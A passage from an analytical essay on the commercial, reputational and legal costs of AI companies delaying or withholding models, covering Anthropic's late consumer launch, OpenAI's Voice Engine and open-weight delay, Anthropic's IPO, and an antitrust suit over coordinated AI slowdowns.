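Anthropic probably lost the most in standing with the general public. Amodei has said that the company probably lost the lead in consumer AI by holding back Claude in 2022, and the present market is consistent with this. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, described Claude as "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

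The delay's share of this gap is much harder to estimate. Anthropic lacked infrastructure, so an earlier launch might have made Claude famous for a few weeks and then driven people away with outages.

Google's experience also suggests that a company can recover from arriving late. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after a Bard advertisement contained a factual error. The loss reflected a mistake in a hurried launch and investors' fears about Google's search business as much as the decision to hold back LaMDA. By October 2026, Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Google could promote its chatbot through Search and Android phones. Anthropic had nothing similar, so it was less able to make up for a late start.

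Anthropic recovered by selling mainly to businesses. InterCapital puts its annualized revenue at only $87 million in January 2024, ten months after Claude's launch, and estimates that about 85% of its revenue now comes from business customers. The other 15% would still be about $7 billion a year at the May 2026 rate. Parekh says Anthropic used to be second to OpenAI but is ahead for now.

This makes the formula hard to apply. Anthropic may never win back the consumers it lost in 2022, but losing them may have pushed it toward selling to businesses, a more profitable market. If it would have chosen businesses anyway, it lost a great deal of fame through the delay but perhaps not much money.

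### Voice Engine and the open-weight model: small losses for OpenAI

ElevenLabs grew quickly while OpenAI kept Voice Engine closed. Investors valued the start-up at $1.1 billion in January 2024, two months before OpenAI announced Voice Engine. The valuation rose to $3.3 billion in January 2025 and $11 billion in February 2026. ElevenLabs said it ended 2025 with an annual revenue run-rate of more than $330 million.

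That growth is a poor measure of what OpenAI gave up, because ElevenLabs sells other services besides cloned voices and OpenAI had planned to charge about a seventh as much. At OpenAI's price, the same volume of speech would have brought in around $45 million a year. The lower price would have attracted more customers, but OpenAI was unlikely to have taken the whole market. The lost revenue was small for a company that takes in billions of dollars, which may be one reason OpenAI could keep the tool closed for so long.

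The July 2025 delay of OpenAI's open-weight model cost the company even less revenue, because it gives the weights away, but the delay could hurt its standing among developers. When gpt-oss came out that August, Artificial Analysis rated the larger version as the most capable American open-weight model, but behind models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alibaba had released its model during OpenAI's three-week delay, while DeepSeek's was already out, so the delay probably lowered OpenAI's ranking by one place. OpenAI's six years without an open-weight language model did far more to let Chinese developers take the lead.

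### Praise, suspicion and investors

Reputation is hard to include in the formula because the same decision can impress one group and annoy another. Outside experts praised OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding GPT-2 cost the company no sales but brought accusations of hype. The size of the effect is unknown, because no published survey of these cases measures how many customers came to think better or worse of the company.

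Axios reported in August 2026 that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, while another considered the company's warnings credible and doubted that anyone else in the industry would speak so frankly.

Anthropic's S-1 suggests that the company did not expect costly delays to attract shareholders. Mowshowitz found that it played down both the danger from AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and tried to sound like a normal business. Anthropic also made clear that it would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The filing did disclose the risks, however, and CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* (2026) put them first in its headline.

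Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the first trades were 34% above the offer price, which would value the company at about $2 trillion. Anthropic's record of delays and its fight with the government therefore did not put investors off. The high price is not evidence that they paid extra for caution, since revenue had grown several times over within a year.

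Future delays may be more expensive than past ones because Anthropic has committed to pay for computing power whether or not it has a new model to sell. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in the S-1, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company could redirect some of that capacity during a delay, but shareholders can now see each quarter how the delay affected sales. Still, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford a long delay.

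Slowing down can also help the companies that do it. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the leading companies may be sincere when they call for slower frontier development, but that a slower pace would also give them time to reduce the imbalances that build up as models advance. A company that releases a new flagship every few weeks has little time to earn back what it spent on the last one. If all the leaders slowed down together, none would lose customers to the others, and the share of spending they never recover would fall close to zero.

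### The antitrust suit

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

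US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, but it generally does not stop one company from delaying its own product. The subscribers therefore have to show that the companies actually agreed, and similar public statements by several executives aren't enough. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra would not violate the law if OpenAI made it alone. Anthropic's refusal to slow down in August, when OpenAI did, also weakens the claim that the companies coordinated a slowdown.

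The cost of the suit is unknown. If the subscribers win, a court can award them three times their losses, but they would first have to show what slower development had cost them as paying chatbot users. The companies will have legal expenses in any case.

The greater harm may be to cooperation on safety, because the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against even discussing a joint delay. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance. Clear guidance could specify what developers may share, such as test results and methods for building safeguards, without letting them agree on launch dates. Each company would still bear the losses from its own delays.
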